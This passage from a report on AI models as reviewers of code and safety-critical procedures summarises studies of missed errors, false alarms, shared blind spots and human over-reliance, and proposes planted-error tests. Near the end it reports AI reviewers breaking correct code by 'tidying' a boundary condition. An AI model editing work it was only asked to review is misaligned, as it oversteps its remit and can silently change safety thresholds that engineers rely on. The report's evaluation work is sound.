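The strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted the fix in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong fixes (59%) and rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the fix lacked, so some of those acceptances were arguably reasonable.

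Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report worse results. Ten current models judged code that AI agents had written, half of it wrong, and were right only 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. In both studies the wrong code had already passed some testing, so its errors were probably harder to find than average, like those an author leaves in a draft.

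Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a reviewer when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 drafts in 1,000 contain an error, and an AI catches half of these but objects to 9% of the correct drafts. It raises 5 real alarms and 89 false ones. A reviewer who finds that 18 out of 19 objections are baseless may stop reading them carefully. Developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) similarly worried that false alarms would distract them from real problems.

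### Which errors they find

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of documents as well as code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, including tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The table gives the share of these errors that a reviewer found in one reading.

| Planted error | Claude, in a new session | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 58% |
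| Internal contradiction | 37% | 53% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Missing context | 13% | 26% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 saw the original request and Claude did not, so the columns don't compare the models alone. Both models were much better at finding errors in the text than omissions. They may therefore miss deletions such as "or potential loss", although a reviewer with the previous version could find those by comparing the two. Only about three in ten of the models' findings matched a planted error, but some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody planted.

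In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) separates errors of logic from errors that take special knowledge to spot. One program treated an aircraft as due for maintenance only when it had passed the limits on both flying hours and flights, when passing either limit should have been enough. Claude noticed this error every time.

Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, much as someone at Vogtle transposed the thresholds for two monitors. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed the swap in all five attempts, and Claude described the swapped values as correct. Google's Gemini caught it all five times. All four models tested missed an error in a rule about hospital diagnosis codes. Zietsman tested only five programs in each experiment, so the results suggest a pattern but do not give reliable rates.

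The aviation rule is public, but the right threshold for one plant's vent monitor may not be in any model's training data. An AI that sees only the draft therefore can't tell that 200 should be 100. Like a human reviewer, it needs the airflow drawing.

An AI may be most useful for reading material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several were impressed that the AI had examined the authors' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened it. At a plant, an AI could compare every threshold in the classification matrix with the bases document, the calculations and the alarm settings.

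Giving the AI all the documents at once may be a mistake. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test on 350 code changes, found that adding whole files without structure made models worse at noticing faults that depended on context. The AI would probably do better checking one threshold at a time against the few passages that mention it.

### What people do with an AI's comments

If an AI catches a third of the errors that a human reviewer misses, a third fewer errors escape. But if the reviewer relaxes and misses 15 errors in 100 instead of 10, the AI catches 5 of them and 10 still escape, as many as without the AI. Whether reviewers relax therefore matters as much as how well the AI performs.

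*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which some reviewers saw fixes that an AI had written in response to their comments. Their reviews took longer, and engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's work before approving a change. The delay went away when Meta showed the fixes to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers. These reviewers did not simply defer to the AI, but the trial measured review time, not missed errors. Reviewers may also defer more readily to an AI that reports "no problems found", because that gives them a reason to stop looking instead of a new fix to check.

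As automated review spread at the software company that He and colleagues followed, human review became less common, but the growing number of changes may have caused the decline.

Developers expect to divide the work with AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 71% agreed that their reviews were shifting towards matters such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI made this possible by dealing with low-level faults. Leaving such faults to AI is fine for spelling and layout, but in a decision rule, low-level details such as an "or" or a comparison symbol determine the emergency class. A human reviewer who left those details to the AI would give up the most important part of the check.

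*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the AI's suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. Some of the rejected suggestions were probably wrong or trivial, so the low rate does not show that programmers ignored good advice.

### Whether an AI check is independent

One argument for AI review is that it restores the independence that colleagues lose. The AI did not train alongside the initiator, and an organisation can start it in a new session that contains none of the drafting conversation. A new session may help even when a model reviews its own work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui on 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when these appeared to come from elsewhere.

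Song's later experiment gives weaker support. Claude scored only slightly higher in a new session than in the one where it had written the text, and the difference could have been due to chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two separate Claude reviews found 64. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

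The usual objection to an AI reviewer applies mainly when it checks another AI's draft. The two models may miss the same errors because they share training data and often a prompt (the instructions and documents they receive). Training data is the harder problem, because a plant cannot change it and choosing another company's model does little to avoid it. The studies of correlated errors compare models with each other, so they do not show how often an AI misses the same errors as an engineer.

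Rewording a shared prompt does not seem to make models' errors more independent. Kohli tried several versions, and the errors stayed just as correlated, or slightly more so when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The information in the prompt probably matters more. Any competent model given the initiator's out-of-date airflow for the vent monitor will repeat the wrong threshold, but a model given the current drawing can get the right one, even if it also wrote the draft. The person who chooses the documents may therefore affect independence more than the person who chooses the model.

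Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer without an outside reference can only check a text against itself, so organisations should first write tests that a computer can run. For the three-barrier rule, an ordinary program could compare the draft's results with a person's list of the 27 correct classes. The program has no training data in common with any author or reviewer. Zietsman's tests caught every planted fault, but whoever wrote the tests knew where the faults were. The approach still suits a rule with few enough cases to list in full, and the AI can then look for ambiguous wording and contradictions elsewhere in the documents.

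An AI reviewer should also report problems without editing the draft. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) includes cases in which an AI reviewer broke correct code, once by tidying a delicate boundary condition. In a decision rule, similar tidying could change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".

### Testing the arrangements on old procedures

An organisation can compare review arrangements by planting errors in procedures it no longer uses. Somebody outside the test first checks the old rules against their sources and corrects any real errors. That person then plants new ones, such as a deleted condition, a transposed threshold, a changed symbol or a number beyond a monitor's range, and confirms that each would change or delay a classification. Some documents should contain no errors, so that the organisation can measure false alarms.

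The organisation then assigns the documents at random to the three arrangements. It also needs to test two people without an AI, to measure what the present system catches, and three people, to find out whether the AI adds more than another colleague would. No reviewer should see the same document twice. The organisation should judge every arrangement by the number of errors left in the text when the last person approves it.

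To test whether an AI drafter and an AI reviewer share a blind spot, the organisation has to use mistakes the drafter made itself, not planted errors. The drafter first writes rules from the source documents. Experts then derive the answers themselves to find its mistakes, and the organisation counts how many of them the AI reviewer and the human reviewer each catch. For human drafts, the best equivalent is a set of real errors that the organisation's past reviews missed.

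Published procedures are a poor choice for testing an AI reviewer, since the model may have seen the correct wording in training. Shen and colleagues checked for this by asking Opus 5.5 to write the official fix from the problem description alone. An organisation could use unpublished procedures, or change some thresholds in both the procedure and the sources they come from, so that an answer remembered from training would be wrong.

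To find out whether people review less carefully when they expect an AI check, the organisation should tell some reviewers that an AI will also check the document and tell others nothing about AI. Both groups list their findings before seeing any AI comments. If the reviewers who expect an AI check find fewer errors, they are relying on it. Reviewers then read the AI's comments and write a second list. Comparing the two lists shows which errors the AI helped them find and which correct passages its comments led them to change.

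A person should judge whether each finding identifies a planted error. Song's automatic method could give credit for the right line number even if the reviewer had misunderstood the fault. Each AI review also needs several runs. By Song's count, the same Claude model found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors in three runs.

The test needs many errors to tell good arrangements apart. If one arrangement misses 30 errors out of 300 and another misses 18 out of a different 300, the difference could still be due to chance. A single plant would struggle to prepare that many errors, but several plants could pool their old procedures and results. They would also need to repeat at least part of the test whenever the supplier changed the model.
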